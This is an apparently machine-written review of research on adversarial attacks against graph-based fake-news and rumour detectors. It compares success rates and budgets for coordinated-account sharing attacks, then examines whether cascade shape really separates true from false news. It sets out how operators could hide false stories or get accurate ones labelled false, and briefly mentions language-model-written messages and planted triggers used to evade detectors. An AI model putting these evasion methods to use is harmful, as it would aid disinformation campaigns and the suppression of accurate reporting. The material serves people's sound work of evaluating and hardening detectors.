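Chen and colleagues also tested how much an attacker loses by being unable to delete links. They trained a GCN to sort the scientific papers in two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, by topic. For each paper, they then tried adding or deleting each possible link, one at a time. Adding one link could change the predicted topic of 80 percent of the papers in Cora and 85 percent in Citeseer. Deleting one could do so for only 14 percent in each, and adding a link also worked on all of those papers.

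That greatly weakens the argument that detectors are safe because nobody can remove ordinary users' shares. But the percentages do not apply to news. A paper in these networks has three or four links on average, while a story in Wang and colleagues' Politifact graph has about 1,850. The test also allowed a link to any other paper, whereas an operator can use only the accounts it controls.

### Changing what existing sharers share

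In all the additions so far, a coordinated account shares the target story for the first time, which Wang and colleagues call a direct attack. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared the target then share other stories. The target gains no new sharers, but a two-round detector's verdict on it can still change, just as Ben's share of the third article could change the verdict on the water story.

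For example, suppose a detector scores each account by the average score of the stories it has shared, and scores a target story by the average score of its sharers. The target has ten sharers. Seven are ordinary accounts with a score of +0.1. The other three are coordinated, and each has shared the target and one other story, both with a score of +0.8. The average over the ten is +0.31, so the detector calls the target false. The coordinated accounts then make twelve new shares, four each, all of other stories with a score of −0.8. Each coordinated account's score drops to −0.27 and the target's average drops to −0.01, which changes the verdict.

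Each coordinated account still counts for only a tenth of the target's average, which limits the effect. If the target had 97 ordinary sharers instead of seven, the same twelve shares would lower its average only from 0.12 to 0.09. Indirect influence therefore depends on how many of the existing sharers the operator controls, and a large audience weakens it just as it weakens direct influence.

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a review of the field, warns that one well-chosen change can shift a prediction far from the change itself. The number of message-passing rounds limits that distance. With two rounds, a change can affect the prediction for a target story from no farther away than the other stories its sharers have shared.

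Wang and colleagues expect real operators to prefer indirect attacks because they are less obvious, and used them in most of their experiments. They may have understated the effect by keeping each account's node features, which summarise its past posts, fixed during the attack. They reasoned that each account added only a few shares, but on a real platform new posts would eventually change the summary as well as the edges. New posts would also change the features used by tree-based detectors such as UPFD, which describes each sharer by its latest 200 tweets. An account could change its contribution to an old story's tree, without adding a node, by posting about something else before the detector collected its tweets.

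Adding a link between a suspicious group of messages and a less suspicious one can make the first look better but also make the second look worse, as Lyu and colleagues point out. Accounts that share accurate stories to improve their record may therefore cast some suspicion on those stories. If an operator has several rumours to protect, helping one may expose another.

### What limits an attacker

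Attack studies rule out changes to other people's shares and also limit what the operator's own accounts can do. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) assumes that the detector was trained on clean data, and that the attacker doesn't know the detector's weights and controls only a limited number of accounts. Lyu and colleagues are stricter in one respect, because their attacker can connect its accounts only to messages it also controls.

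Such caps represent a limited budget. The calculations above were based on a ready supply of accounts at −0.8, but an account gets such a score by having a history like those of people who share accurate news, and new bots have almost no history. In Wang and colleagues' Politifact tests, the attacker had 100 bots but only 20 crowd workers, the group with the most convincing records and the highest cost. The researchers picked real users from the data and assumed that the attacker controlled what those users shared next, so the tests leave out the time and expense of building up an account.

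Changing the pattern is also hardest where an operator has most to gain. Lyu and colleagues weight each rumour by its influence, because a rumour that reaches many people is worth more to its author if it escapes detection. But such a rumour has the most ordinary sharers for coordinated accounts to outweigh. Campaigns may also do little to shape the popular cascades they join. Salamanos, Jensen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* that ordinary users drove the viral cascades.

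In these tests, hiding a detector's type and weights protects it less than one might expect. Lyu and colleagues' attacker knows neither, but it adds links, sees how the detector then ranks the messages by suspicion, and learns from many rounds of trial and error. A platform that removes the most suspicious messages does not publish the ranking, so outsiders would see at most that a post had disappeared or received a label, often without knowing whether a detector or a moderator was responsible. On a live platform, the shares from every failed attempt could also stay in the platform's records, making practice harder. The accounts' operator could practise on a substitute detector instead, but success would then depend on how closely the substitute matched the real one.

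## What attacks on trained detectors have achieved

Between 2022 and 2025, four groups of researchers trained detectors on recorded social-media data, added links from accounts they controlled, and measured how the verdicts changed. They had some success against every design they tried, but their success rates varied widely. The same type of detector, under nominally the same attack, misclassified 97 percent of false Politifact stories in one paper and 21 percent in another.

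### Pushing a rumour down the list

Lyu and colleagues attacked a detector that ranks messages by how likely they are to be rumours, assuming that the platform removes the top-ranked messages. The detector is a variant of the GCN that learns separate weights for each type of link between accounts, messages and comments. They trained it on the links alone, without any text, so this evaluation is the closest of the four to testing structure alone.

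The attacker wants its most influential rumours to rank low. Lyu and colleagues express this as a score for the attacker to reduce:

$$J=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{r_i\le m}\frac{w_i}{\log(r_i+1)}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated influence of rumour *i* and *r<sub>i</sub>* is its place in the list. Rumours below place *m* contribute nothing, and *Z* scales the result to between 0 and 1. A rumour in third place contributes half as much as it would in first, because log 4 is twice log 2.

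In a ranking, one message can only move down if another moves up. Suppose the platform removes the top three messages, and an operator has rumours in third and fourth place. If the operator pushes the first rumour down one place, the second moves up to third and the platform removes that one instead. The operator does better if somebody else's message moves into third place, and Lyu and colleagues designed their attack to look for such exchanges. The platform may then remove an accurate message. This happens because it removes a fixed number of messages. A platform that removed everything above a fixed probability would remove fewer messages after a successful attack.

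The attacker controlled a randomly chosen fifth of the authors, along with their messages, and a program learned by trial and error which links to add. The table shows scores, multiplied by 100, for the largest number of links tested on each dataset. Pheme is a collection of rumours about breaking news. Its reduced version has about one rumour for every five other messages, which is closer to real conditions.

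| Data | Target rumours | Added links | Score before attack | Fall, random links | Fall, best simple rule | Fall, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 213 | 80 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Twitter | 171 | 60 | 63.5 | 2.3 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| Pheme | 180 | 60 | 45.1 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Pheme, reduced | 84 | 30 | 31.8 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

The learned attack cut the score by 43 percent on Twitter but only 9 percent on Weibo. On the reduced Pheme data, it barely beat a simple hand-written rule. The first links caused most of the drop. On Twitter, the first 30 lowered the score by 25.2 points and the next 30 by only 2.1. The score does not measure how many rumours escaped removal, so these results are not directly comparable with the success rates in the other three papers.

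A bigger limitation is that Lyu and colleagues attacked rumours from the detector's own training data. The detector was 98 percent accurate on the Weibo messages it had trained on and 66 percent accurate on new ones. On Twitter the figures were 85 and 69 percent. A detector that has memorised its training messages may respond to added links differently from one that has learned a general rule. On new messages from the reduced Pheme data, the detector was 71 percent accurate, while labelling every message a non-rumour would be about 83 percent accurate. The experiment shows that added links can manipulate a purely structural detector, but few platforms would want to use a detector this inaccurate on new messages.

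### A few hundred extra shares

Wang and colleagues attacked detectors that use the links as well as the text of stories and users' past posts. In the Politifact user-post graph, their attacker had 170 accounts: 100 bots that could add one share each, 50 cyborgs that could add three, and 20 crowd workers that could add five. This allowed 350 new shares for 62 target stories, or fewer than six per story, while the average story in the graph has about 1,850. On Gossipcop, the attacker had 1,600 accounts and 3,000 shares for 1,547 targets. A learning program tried combinations of shares and was steered towards those that changed the most verdicts.

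The main results are for indirect attacks, in which accounts that have already shared a target story then share other stories. The table gives success rates in percent, with rates for randomly chosen shares in brackets.

| Detector | False, Politifact | False, Gossipcop | True, Politifact | True, Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 92 (45) | 64 (28) | 31 (33) | 89 (22) |
| GAT | 33 (14) | 21 (6) | 22 (11) | 18 (8) |
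| GraphSAGE | 28 (13) | 36 (25) | 19 (15) | 28 (14) |

The GCN was by far the weakest detector. Attacks using only bots, with one share each, had an 82 percent success rate against it on false Politifact stories. Random shares had a 45 percent success rate, although the detector's ordinary error rate was only 13 percent. The other two designs resisted attacks with the same budget far better, so the result reflects the GCN more than user-post graphs in general.

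The GAT's 33 percent may not apply to false stories in general either. Wang and colleagues found that stories with scores close to the detector's cut-off were easier to flip. For example, the attack on the GAT succeeded for 33 percent of the false Politifact stories with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and for 18 percent of the others. But the main result for the same detector and dataset is also 33 percent. An average over both groups would normally lie between 18 and 33 percent, so either nearly all the targets were close to the cut-off or the main table excludes those that weren't. Wang and colleagues don't say which. If the table excludes them, the GCN's 92 percent also covers only stories with scores close to the cut-off.

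Outsiders' true success rates might also be lower than these figures. Wang and colleagues give the accuracy of the attacker's substitute detectors but don't describe a separate set for testing the attack, so the reported rates may well come from the same models the attacker practised on.

The test of popularity's effect used a much smaller budget of 10 crowd workers on Politifact and 50 on Gossipcop. The GCN's fall from 30 to 6 percent on Politifact comes from this test. The GAT's rate fell from 16 percent for false stories with fewer than 10 shares to 14 percent for those with 10 to 99, and 3 percent for those with 100 or more. GraphSAGE's rate fell from 21 to 11 to 3 percent across the same groups. Popularity diluting the attack explains only part of this drop. Even when attacked, stories with 100 or more shares had an error rate well below the detectors' ordinary 13 to 20 percent, so popular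 false stories were probably easier to classify in the first place.

Wang and colleagues also compared indirect attacks with direct ones, in which the accounts share the target itself. The accounts had good records, and the targets were false stories with fewer than 10 shares. Against the GAT, the direct attack's success rate was 82 percent higher than the indirect attack's on Politifact and 148 percent higher on Gossipcop. Against the GCN and GraphSAGE, the direct attack had a lower success rate than the indirect one. An operator who did not know the design of a platform's detector would therefore not know which attack to choose.

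### Doubling a story's audience

Wang and colleagues avoided attacking propagation trees because they thought an attacker would need too many accounts. Zhu and colleagues did attack them, with a much larger budget. For each target story, the attacker could add as many new posts, each from a different account, as the story had original sharers, or about 130 for an average Politifact tree.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight detectors. Three use the user-post graph, and one, called DECOR, links stories that have sharers in common. The other four, Bi-GCN and three versions of UPFD with different GNNs, use propagation trees. They trained the detectors on 20 percent of the stories in the UPFD datasets and attacked the 70 percent they had set aside for testing, which is about 220 stories on Politifact and 3,800 on Gossipcop. The attacker used calculations from its substitute detectors to estimate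 which new posts would have the largest effect. Zhu and colleagues repeated each attack ten times and, unlike Wang and colleagues, published the error rates before the attack. The table shows the percentage of stories misclassified before and after.

| Detector | False, Politifact | True, Politifact | False, Gossipcop | True, Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 20 → 100 | 4 → 95 | 2 → 57 | 8 → 100 |
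| GraphSAGE | 27 → 85 | 12 → 70 | 10 → 92 | 2 → 91 |
| GAT | 21 → 70 | 10 → 55 | 4 → 23 | 3 → 48 |
| DECOR | 18 → 92 | 10 → 37 | 7 → 78 | 4 → 24 |
| UPFD with GCN | 26 → 98 | 10 → 72 | 2 → 85 | 5 → 84 |
| UPFD with GraphSAGE | 26 → 96 | 13 → 86 | 2 → 68 | 5 → 68 |
| UPFD with GAT | 27 → 48 | 14 → 52 | 2 → 75 | 6 → 64 |
| Bi-GCN | 21 → 91 | 10 → 92 | 4 → 63 | 5 → 78 |

So tree-based detectors can be fooled. Wang and colleagues were right that an attack on these detectors might take many accounts, since this one doubled each story's audience. They also objected that simple measurements would catch so many additions, but that remains untested because none of the eight detectors checks for suspicious additions.

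The number of new posts mattered much less than which accounts made them and what they contained. When randomly chosen accounts doubled the audience, the error rate on false Politifact stories rose only from 21 to 22 percent for Bi-GCN and from 26 to 29 percent for UPFD with a GCN. Comparing this with the full attack is somewhat unfair in Bi-GCN's case, because Bi-GCN reads the text of posts, and the random accounts made empty posts while the full attack reused the wording of existing ones.

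The attacker does not know how a detector builds its graph. However, its substitute models use a user-post graph and a propagation tree, and seven of the eight detectors use one or the other. The substitutes also learn from the same training stories as the detectors. DECOR, the eighth detector, is the best test of whether the attack works on an unfamiliar graph, and the results are mixed. The attack raised DECOR's error rate on false Politifact stories from 18 to 92 percent, but its error rate on true Gossipcop stories only from 4 to 24 percent.

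An attack that has to work on several kinds of graph can also be weaker on any one of them. Zhu and colleagues compared their multi-graph attack with an older method, adapted for the comparison, that targets only the user-post graph. The older method raised the GCN's error rate on false Gossipcop stories to 77 percent, while theirs raised it to 57 percent.

Attacks succeeded less often on more popular stories, even though the budget grew in proportion to the audience. Under the simple averaging described earlier, a proportional budget should offset the effect of popularity. One possible reason, which Zhu and colleagues suggest when discussing larger budgets, is that the attacker uses its most influential accounts first, so each further account adds less. They examined only stories with fewer than 100 sharers, where the tree-based detectors seemed less sensitive to popularity than those using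 the user-post graph.

### The same accounts against five detectors

Zeng and colleagues used the smaller budget, giving their attacker the same numbers of bots, cyborgs and crowd workers as in Wang and colleagues' tests, and the same numbers of targets, 62 and 1,547. The attacker did not know the detector's weights but could see the verdict after each change. It grouped closely connected accounts and stories, then used a learning program to search for useful shares within the target's group.

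Besides the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE, they tested Bi-GCN and GCAN, another detector that uses attention. Before the attack, the five detectors were 81 to 85 percent accurate on Politifact and 89 to 94 percent on Gossipcop. The success rates below are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Detector | False, Politifact | True, Politifact | False, Gossipcop | True, Gossipcop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 31 | 56 | 87 | 52 |
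| GAT | 41 | 69 | 90 | 32 |
| GraphSAGE | 41 | 49 | 21 | 42 |
| Bi-GCN | 28 | 45 | 60 | 47 |
| GCAN | 34 | 19 | 88 | 46 |

GraphSAGE tied for weakest on false Politifact stories but was by far the strongest on false Gossipcop stories. The GCN, which Wang and colleagues had found very fragile, did better than three of the others on false Politifact stories.

The attack combined shares of the target story with shares of true and false stories in the same group. On false Gossipcop stories, sharing only the target had a success rate of 85 percent against the GAT and 74 percent against the GCN. Against Bi-GCN, sharing only the target succeeded 28 percent of the time, and the full combination succeeded 60 percent of the time.

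Popularity offered much less protection here than in Wang and colleagues' test. GraphSAGE misclassified 44 percent of false Politifact stories with fewer than 10 shares, 40 percent of those with 10 to 99, and 35 percent of those with 100 or more. In the same comparison, Wang and colleagues' method produced rates of 38, 32 and 24 percent. In their original test, which used 10 accounts instead of 170, the rates were 21, 11 and 3 percent. Some of that difference may come from the detectors, but the larger number of accounts probably explains much of it. The protection that popularity gives therefore depends on how many accounts the operator can use.

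### Making true stories look false

These papers mostly discuss hiding false stories, but three of the four groups also measured attacks on true ones, and many of those attacks succeeded. Under Zhu and colleagues' attack, Bi-GCN labelled 92 percent of the true Politifact stories as false, up from 10 percent. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the GCN misclassified 89 percent of true Gossipcop stories and 64 percent of false ones.

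Neither true nor false stories are consistently easier to attack. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the GCN was more vulnerable on false stories in Politifact and on true stories in Gossipcop. Zeng and colleagues found the reverse on both datasets. Part of the reason may be the detector's threshold for labelling a story false. If a detector tends to label stories true, it will take a smaller change to flip the label of a false story than of a true one.

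Attacks on true stories might also cost less, though none of the groups estimated the cost. Hiding a false story takes expensive accounts with convincing records, while discrediting a true one takes accounts that look untrustworthy, which a spreader of hoaxes probably already has. A targeted newspaper could do little in response, since it cannot remove other people's shares of its article.

The harm from getting an accurate story labeled false depends on what the platform does with the label. If the label only sends the story to a human fact-checker, the attack wastes some of the checker's time. If the platform automatically shows the story to fewer people, an operator could use the detector to suppress accurate reporting. The popularity tests do not help in judging this risk, because Wang and Zeng and their colleagues tested only false stories, and Zhu and colleagues left out stories with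 100 or more sharers, which include much of the reporting an operator would most want to discredit.

### One attack, three sets of results

Both later groups ran Wang and colleagues' attack again for comparison. The results, in percent, often disagree.

| Stories and detector | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Politifact, GCN | 92 | 97 | 21 |
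| False Politifact, GAT | 33 | 43 | 30 |
| False Politifact, GraphSAGE | 28 | 56 | 35 |
| False Gossipcop, GCN | 64 | 63 | 78 |
| False Gossipcop, GAT | 21 | 21 | 80 |
| False Gossipcop, GraphSAGE | 36 | 31 | 13 |
| True Politifact, GCN | 31 | 81 | 35 |
| True Gossipcop, GCN | 89 | 75 | 41 |

Chance cannot explain the gap between 92 and 21 percent, which is 57 stories versus 13 if all 62 Politifact targets were false. Poor implementation by Zeng and colleagues alone doesn't explain it either, because the attack did better in their tests than in the original ones on false Gossipcop stories, against both the GCN and the GAT.

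One likely cause of the differences between the two papers is a change from indirect to direct attacks. Wang and colleagues' main results are for indirect attacks, while Zeng and colleagues describe the method as linking accounts to the target itself and show this in their worked example. In the original comparison, direct attacks did better against the GAT and worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. The three largest differences between the two papers on false stories fit this pattern. On Politifact, the GCN's figure fell from 92 to 21 percent. On Gossipcop, the GAT's rose from 21 to 80 percent and GraphSAGE's fell from 36 to 13 percent. The other three differences run against the pattern, but they are smaller, at 3 to 14 points.

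Zhu and colleagues also used direct attacks, but their GCN misclassified 97 percent of the false Politifact stories. They added far more sharers, one for every existing sharer, so a direct attack that fails with a handful of accounts may succeed easily with a hundred.

The trained detectors also differed. After random additions, Zeng and colleagues' GCN misclassified 9 percent of false Politifact stories and 36 percent of true ones, so it seems to have tended to classify stories as false. Zhu and colleagues' GCN had the opposite tendency, misclassifying 20 percent of false stories and 4 percent of true ones before any attack. It is harder to make a detector classify a false story as true if it already tends to classify stories as false. Two GCNs with similar overall accuracy can differ in this tendency because of their training stories or settings.

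The stories themselves may explain less of the gap. Zhu and colleagues used the 314 Politifact stories in the UPFD collection, while the other two groups used a graph of 581. Those two groups report identical numbers of users, stories, shares and targets, which suggests that Zeng and colleagues reused Wang and colleagues' published data. If so, even choosing stories near the cut-off would not fully explain the difference, because a story close to one detector's cut-off may be far from another's.

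Zhu and colleagues' attack was also much less effective when others repeated it. Under attack, Bi-GCN misclassified 91 percent of false Politifact stories in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 19 percent in Zeng and colleagues'. The budgets were again very different. Zeng and colleagues also define attacks as changes to the user-post graph, whereas Bi-GCN was built for trees of posts and uses the posts' text, and much of the original attack's effect came through that text.

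A single success rate is therefore weak evidence about a type of detector. The three papers do not settle whether a GAT is safer than a GCN. The GAT was clearly safer on false stories in Wang and colleagues' tests, but slightly less safe on both datasets in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

### Verdicts that were already wrong

All three papers count a story as a success if the detector gets it wrong after the attack, whether or not it was right before. If the error rate was *e* before the attack and *s* after it, the share of correct verdicts that the attack overturned is

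$$f=\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

This assumes that the attack never corrects a detector's mistake, although it can. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, random additions lowered the GCN's error rate on false Politifact stories from 20 to 16 percent.

For Bi-GCN on false Politifact stories, the formula gives (0.91 − 0.21)/0.79, or 89 percent, close to the uncorrected 91 percent. The correction is larger for UPFD with a GAT. The success rate was 48 percent, but the detector had already misclassified 27 percent of the stories before the attack, so the attack overturned only about 29 percent of the correct verdicts.

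Wang and colleagues don't give the error rate on their targets before the attack, so the attack's 28 percent success rate is compatible with quite different estimates of how often it changed a correct verdict. GraphSAGE was 80 percent accurate on Politifact overall. If its errors were just as common among the 62 targets, the attack overturned only about one correct verdict in ten. But if all the targets were false stories that GraphSAGE scored just above 0.5, it had classified every one correctly, and the attack overturned 28 percent of those verdicts.

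The small number of targets adds to the uncertainty. With 62 stories, a success rate of 33 percent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so GraphSAGE's 28 percent is not clearly better than the GAT's 33 percent. The margin is wider if some of the 62 stories were true, and neither group that used them gives a breakdown. Zeng and colleagues report that results usually vary by a few points between their five runs, but every run used the same stories, so this doesn't show how much the results would differ on other stories. Gossipcop's 1,547 targets reduce the margin to about two points, but they are celebrity news stories and are less carefully labeled.

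Other researchers have reused the small Politifact collection in the same way. *MAVS* (Tyagi, Singh and Cherifi, 2025) combined a GAT that reads propagation trees with three programs that examine the text. A version of Wang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy from 97.6 to 74.2 percent. The test set was a fifth of the 314 stories, or about 62, so the fall amounts to about 15 stories. Precision stayed at 100 percent, so all the errors after the attack were in the same direction. The drop is notable because added shares cannot change the article's text or the fact-checks that the other programs consult.

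### No test on a live platform

In all four evaluations, the researchers added entries to a stored record of shares and ran the detector on the result, without any account posting anything. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* raises the question of whether real adversaries have the freedom that attack studies give them. The four evaluations limit the attacker to its own accounts, but they leave out how anyone else would respond.

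On a platform, a hundred new shares could bring a story to new readers, some of whom would share it themselves and again change the evidence the detector reads. Those readers could strengthen the attack or undo it, depending on who they were. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model genuine users' behaviour and plan to do so in later work. The platform might also suspend the accounts partway through the attack or retrain the detector.

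These attacks also differ from real operations in their timing. The attackers work from a record of a story that has finished spreading, so they know how many people shared it and can plan all their additions together. A real operator would have to act while the story was still spreading, without knowing how large the audience would become. The detector would also have less evidence at that stage, which could help the operator.

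A field test would mean spreading false stories to real people through fake accounts, so researchers are unlikely to run one. A platform could safely learn much of the same information by adding simulated shares to a private copy of its records and running its own detector on that copy. No platform seems to have published such a test.

Newer work focuses more on what accounts write than on what they share. *SINCon* (2025) describes an attack that uses a language model to write messages and adds them to a rumour's propagation tree, up to a fixed limit. The attack stops once the detector labels the tree a non-rumour, so the attacker again needs to see verdicts that platforms don't normally reveal. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, cites research on attacks through real users' comments and on hidden triggers planted in propagation-based detectors during training.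 No evaluation from 2026 seems to have tested added shares alone, so the evidence on such attacks still comes from detectors designed between 2016 and 2023 and from Twitter and Weibo data collected by 2021.

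## The view that structure carried little of the signal

Arguments about faking the shape of a story's spread depend on the shape differing between true and false stories. If it differs very little, whether anyone can fake it hardly matters, and a detector that uses the spread must get most of its accuracy from something else, such as who shares the story.

The belief that the shape of a story's spread matters comes largely from Vosoughi and colleagues, who studied Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of ten retweet steps. No true story went deeper, but some false ones reached 19. Removing suspected bots did not change the overall result.

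These contrasts describe the largest cascades, and typical ones differ much less. As a check, three students labelled a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. For each measure, Vosoughi and colleagues report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the widest gap between true and false cascades in the share that exceed any given value. It was 0.139 for depth, 0.131 for size and 0.066 for structural virality. So the share of cascades above the best cut-off for depth was 14 percentage points higher for false cascades than for true ones. If half the cascades were false, a classifier using that cut-off would be right about 57 percent of the time. One using structural virality would be right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Combining several measures, or all the cascades of one story, could do better.

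Accounts that spread false stories also differed from those that spread true ones, by 0.136 for the number of accounts they followed and 0.125 for how long they had been on Twitter. Both gaps are about as large as the one for depth. But a cascade has only one depth and may have hundreds of sharers, so small differences between accounts can add up to much stronger evidence.

### Comparing cascades of equal size

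A larger cascade is usually deeper and broader too, because the additional people have to go somewhere in the tree, as Johan Ugander points out in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news*. False stories could therefore look deeper only because they are bigger. Juul and Ugander (2021) tested this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* by comparing true and false cascades with the same number of accounts.

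Suppose a collection has 100 cascades of true stories and 100 of false ones. Whether the story is true or false, small cascades have 10 accounts and an average depth of 2, and large ones have 100 accounts and an average depth of 5.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Small cascades | 90 | 60 |
| Large cascades | 10 | 40 |
| Average depth, all cascades | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Small cascades kept after matching | 60 | 60 |
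| Large cascades kept after matching | 10 | 10 |
| Average depth after matching | 2.4 | 2.4 |

False cascades are deeper on average only because more of them are large. Matching keeps equal numbers of true and false cascades of each size, chosen at random, and the gap disappears. If large false cascades had averaged a depth of 7, the matched average for false cascades would have been 2.7 and a gap would have remained.

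When Juul and Ugander controlled for cascade size in the data from Vosoughi and colleagues, the differences in shape between true and false stories disappeared. False stories still produced bigger cascades, but Juul, in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, reports no significant difference between true and false cascades of the same size. The method does not remove every difference in shape, since Juul and Ugander found that cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed at equal sizes.

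Stanford News (2021) wrote that a true and a false story that each reached 100 people are impossible to tell apart by their diffusion patterns. This claim is stronger than the evidence allows, because a test that finds no significant difference can miss a small one. Matching cascades by size also has to discard any very large false cascade that has no true cascade of similar size, and platforms would most want to identify these large false cascades.

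### Why a more infectious story can have the same shape

Juul gives an explanation based on a standard model of epidemics. Each active sharer can bring in new sharers until it stops. The infectiousness *R*<sub>0</sub> is the average number that each brings in, assuming that the supply of new people never runs out. A cascade of four accounts needs exactly three additions and four stops. *R*<sub>0</sub> affects how likely an addition is, but not which sharer makes it. For a tree *T* with *s* nodes, this gives

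$$P(T)=c_T\,p^{\,s-1}(1-p)^{s},\qquad p=\frac{R_0}{1+R_0}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the next event is an addition rather than a stop. The factor *c<sub>T</sub>* depends on the shape of the tree but not on *R*<sub>0</sub>. Trees of the same size have the same powers of *p* and 1 − *p*, so these powers cancel when one compares such trees.

A three-account tree, for example, is either a broadcast, in which the first account brings in both others, or a chain. The factor is 1 for each, so half of all three-account cascades are broadcasts and half are chains, whatever *R*<sub>0</sub> is. Raising *R*<sub>0</sub> from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the average cascade size from two accounts to five without changing that split.

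If true and false stories differed only in this way, no structural feature could improve a classifier that already used a cascade's size. Even the slight signal that Rosenfeld and colleagues found with their pattern-only classifier could then come from size. Juul also simulated 30,000 cascades for each of two values of *R*<sub>0</sub> in two models. Matching removed the differences between *R*<sub>0</sub> values within each model, but not the differences between models.

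Real sharing is less uniform than in either model, since some accounts have ten followers and others ten million. Juul and Ugander conclude only that their findings are consistent with true and false news spreading by similar mechanisms and differing mainly in how infectious they are.

*Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) provides partial evidence against this view. It examines individual retweets instead of whole cascades, and the differences it found between true and false rumours remained after controlling for cascade size. Falsehood was associated with higher retweet counts, and this association grew stronger at greater depths. But the analysis does not measure how well these differences would predict a rumour's truth, and an average difference over a very large number of retweets can be statistically clear yet of little use for classifying one story.

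A detector can still use a cascade's size as evidence, but size is hard to rely on. A story that will eventually reach 50,000 people looks small in its first hour, when a warning would do the most good. Coordinated accounts can also increase a cascade's size, which could make a true story look false.

### Guessing who reshared from whom

Researchers can count the accounts in a cascade, but they have to infer its depth because Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster. Taken literally, the data give every cascade a depth of 1, as if every account had retweeted the original post directly. Early researchers instead used the name after "RT @" in a retweet's text as its source, but this was mostly inaccurate, according to Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*.

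A common alternative is the method of Goel and colleagues, which *Finding polarized communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* describes in four steps. Researchers group tweets with the same text, sort them by time, assign each retweet a parent, and label the resulting cascades. They choose the parent from the order of the retweets and the links between users.

In the water story, suppose Eve follows Ben and Dev but not Ana. A rule that picks the most recent sharer among the accounts she follows would attach her to Dev and give the cascade a depth of 2. If Eve had actually found Ana's post through a search, the correct depth would be 1, but the data would look the same.

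Vosoughi and colleagues used a similar method, which assumes that people retweet only from accounts they follow. DeVerna and colleagues point out that this assumption now often fails, because posts from accounts a user does not follow make up half or more of X's "For You" feed. Better records would not fully solve the problem, because a user may notice a post when a friend reshares it and then click the share button on the original. Either the friend or the original poster could reasonably be counted as the source.

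The choice of rule greatly changes the tree. DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt the cascades of Vosoughi and colleagues and compared the versions by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two trees share divided by the number that appear in either. For cascades of about 100 accounts or more, the average similarity to the original reconstruction was below 0.2. At that level, two trees with 100 edges each share at most 33 of them. Repeated runs of the same rule also produced very different trees, because the rule involves chance.

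Most of the cascades in this dataset have only one possible shape, so it can't be reconstructed incorrectly. About 84,000 of the roughly 126,000 cascades had no retweets. DeVerna and colleagues could use about 28,000 with three or more accounts, the smallest size at which more than one tree is possible.

DeVerna and colleagues didn't test whether false stories still spread deeper than true ones under other reconstruction rules. A real difference could survive if a rule makes the same errors for both, although random errors would make it harder to see. Poor reconstruction could also have hidden a real difference in shape in the matched comparison.

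However, the errors may differ between the two. A rule that favours accounts with many followers will attach most retweets to a celebrity who posts a story first. If an obscure account posts first, the rule will attach more retweets to later sharers, which makes the tree deeper. Vosoughi and colleagues found that the users who spread false stories had fewer followers, so a difference in follower counts could appear in the data as a difference in depth. This does not affect size, because the number of sharers is the same under every rule.

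### Most replies go straight to the original post

Replies are easier to trace because each one identifies the post it answers. Cui and Jia (2024), in *Propagation Tree Is Not Deep*, measured the reply trees in four labelled datasets used to train rumour detectors. The table gives the average number of replies per tree and the percentage of replies at each level, rounded.

| Collection | Replies per tree | Direct replies to the original post | Replies to those | Deeper replies |
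|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 804 | 65 | 21 | 14 |
| DRWeibo | 62 | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Twitter15 | 50 | 71 | 12 | 17 |
| Twitter16 | 49 | 64 | 12 | 23 |

Only 6 to 11 percent of the direct replies received any reply themselves. Two larger unlabelled collections, each with more than 200,000 posts, had similar trees. According to Cui and Jia, this is because users tend to answer the original post and platforms show popular replies first.

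Shallow trees limit what a graph neural network can gain from the edges. If every reply attaches directly to the original post, the first round of combining features at that post just summarizes all the replies, which a program could also do from an unordered list. The edges add information only where replies attach to other replies, which is about a quarter to a third of the replies in these collections.

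Cui and Jia argue that the few branching discussions hold the most useful evidence, such as someone disputing a denial, and that the many unanswered replies obscure it, so they do not conclude that structure is useless. Their detector deletes or masks parts of each tree during training but usually leaves those discussions intact, and it outperformed earlier detectors on all four collections. But the detector also learns from what people wrote in each branch, so its success doesn't show that the branch's shape is informative.

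### How ranking affects spread

Even a real difference in spread may come partly from the platform. X's feed ranks posts by how likely it estimates a user is to like, repost or answer them. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, examined the version of this algorithm that the company published in 2023. It multiplies each predicted probability *p<sub>k</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* and adds up the results:

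$$S=\sum_k w_k p_k$$

The weight was 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. A post with predicted probabilities of 2 percent for a reply, 5 percent for a retweet and 20 percent for a like scores 0.27 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.42 on these three terms. A second post with probabilities of 1, 8.5 and 40 percent also scores 0.42, because more expected retweets and likes, which take one click, offset the fewer expected replies.

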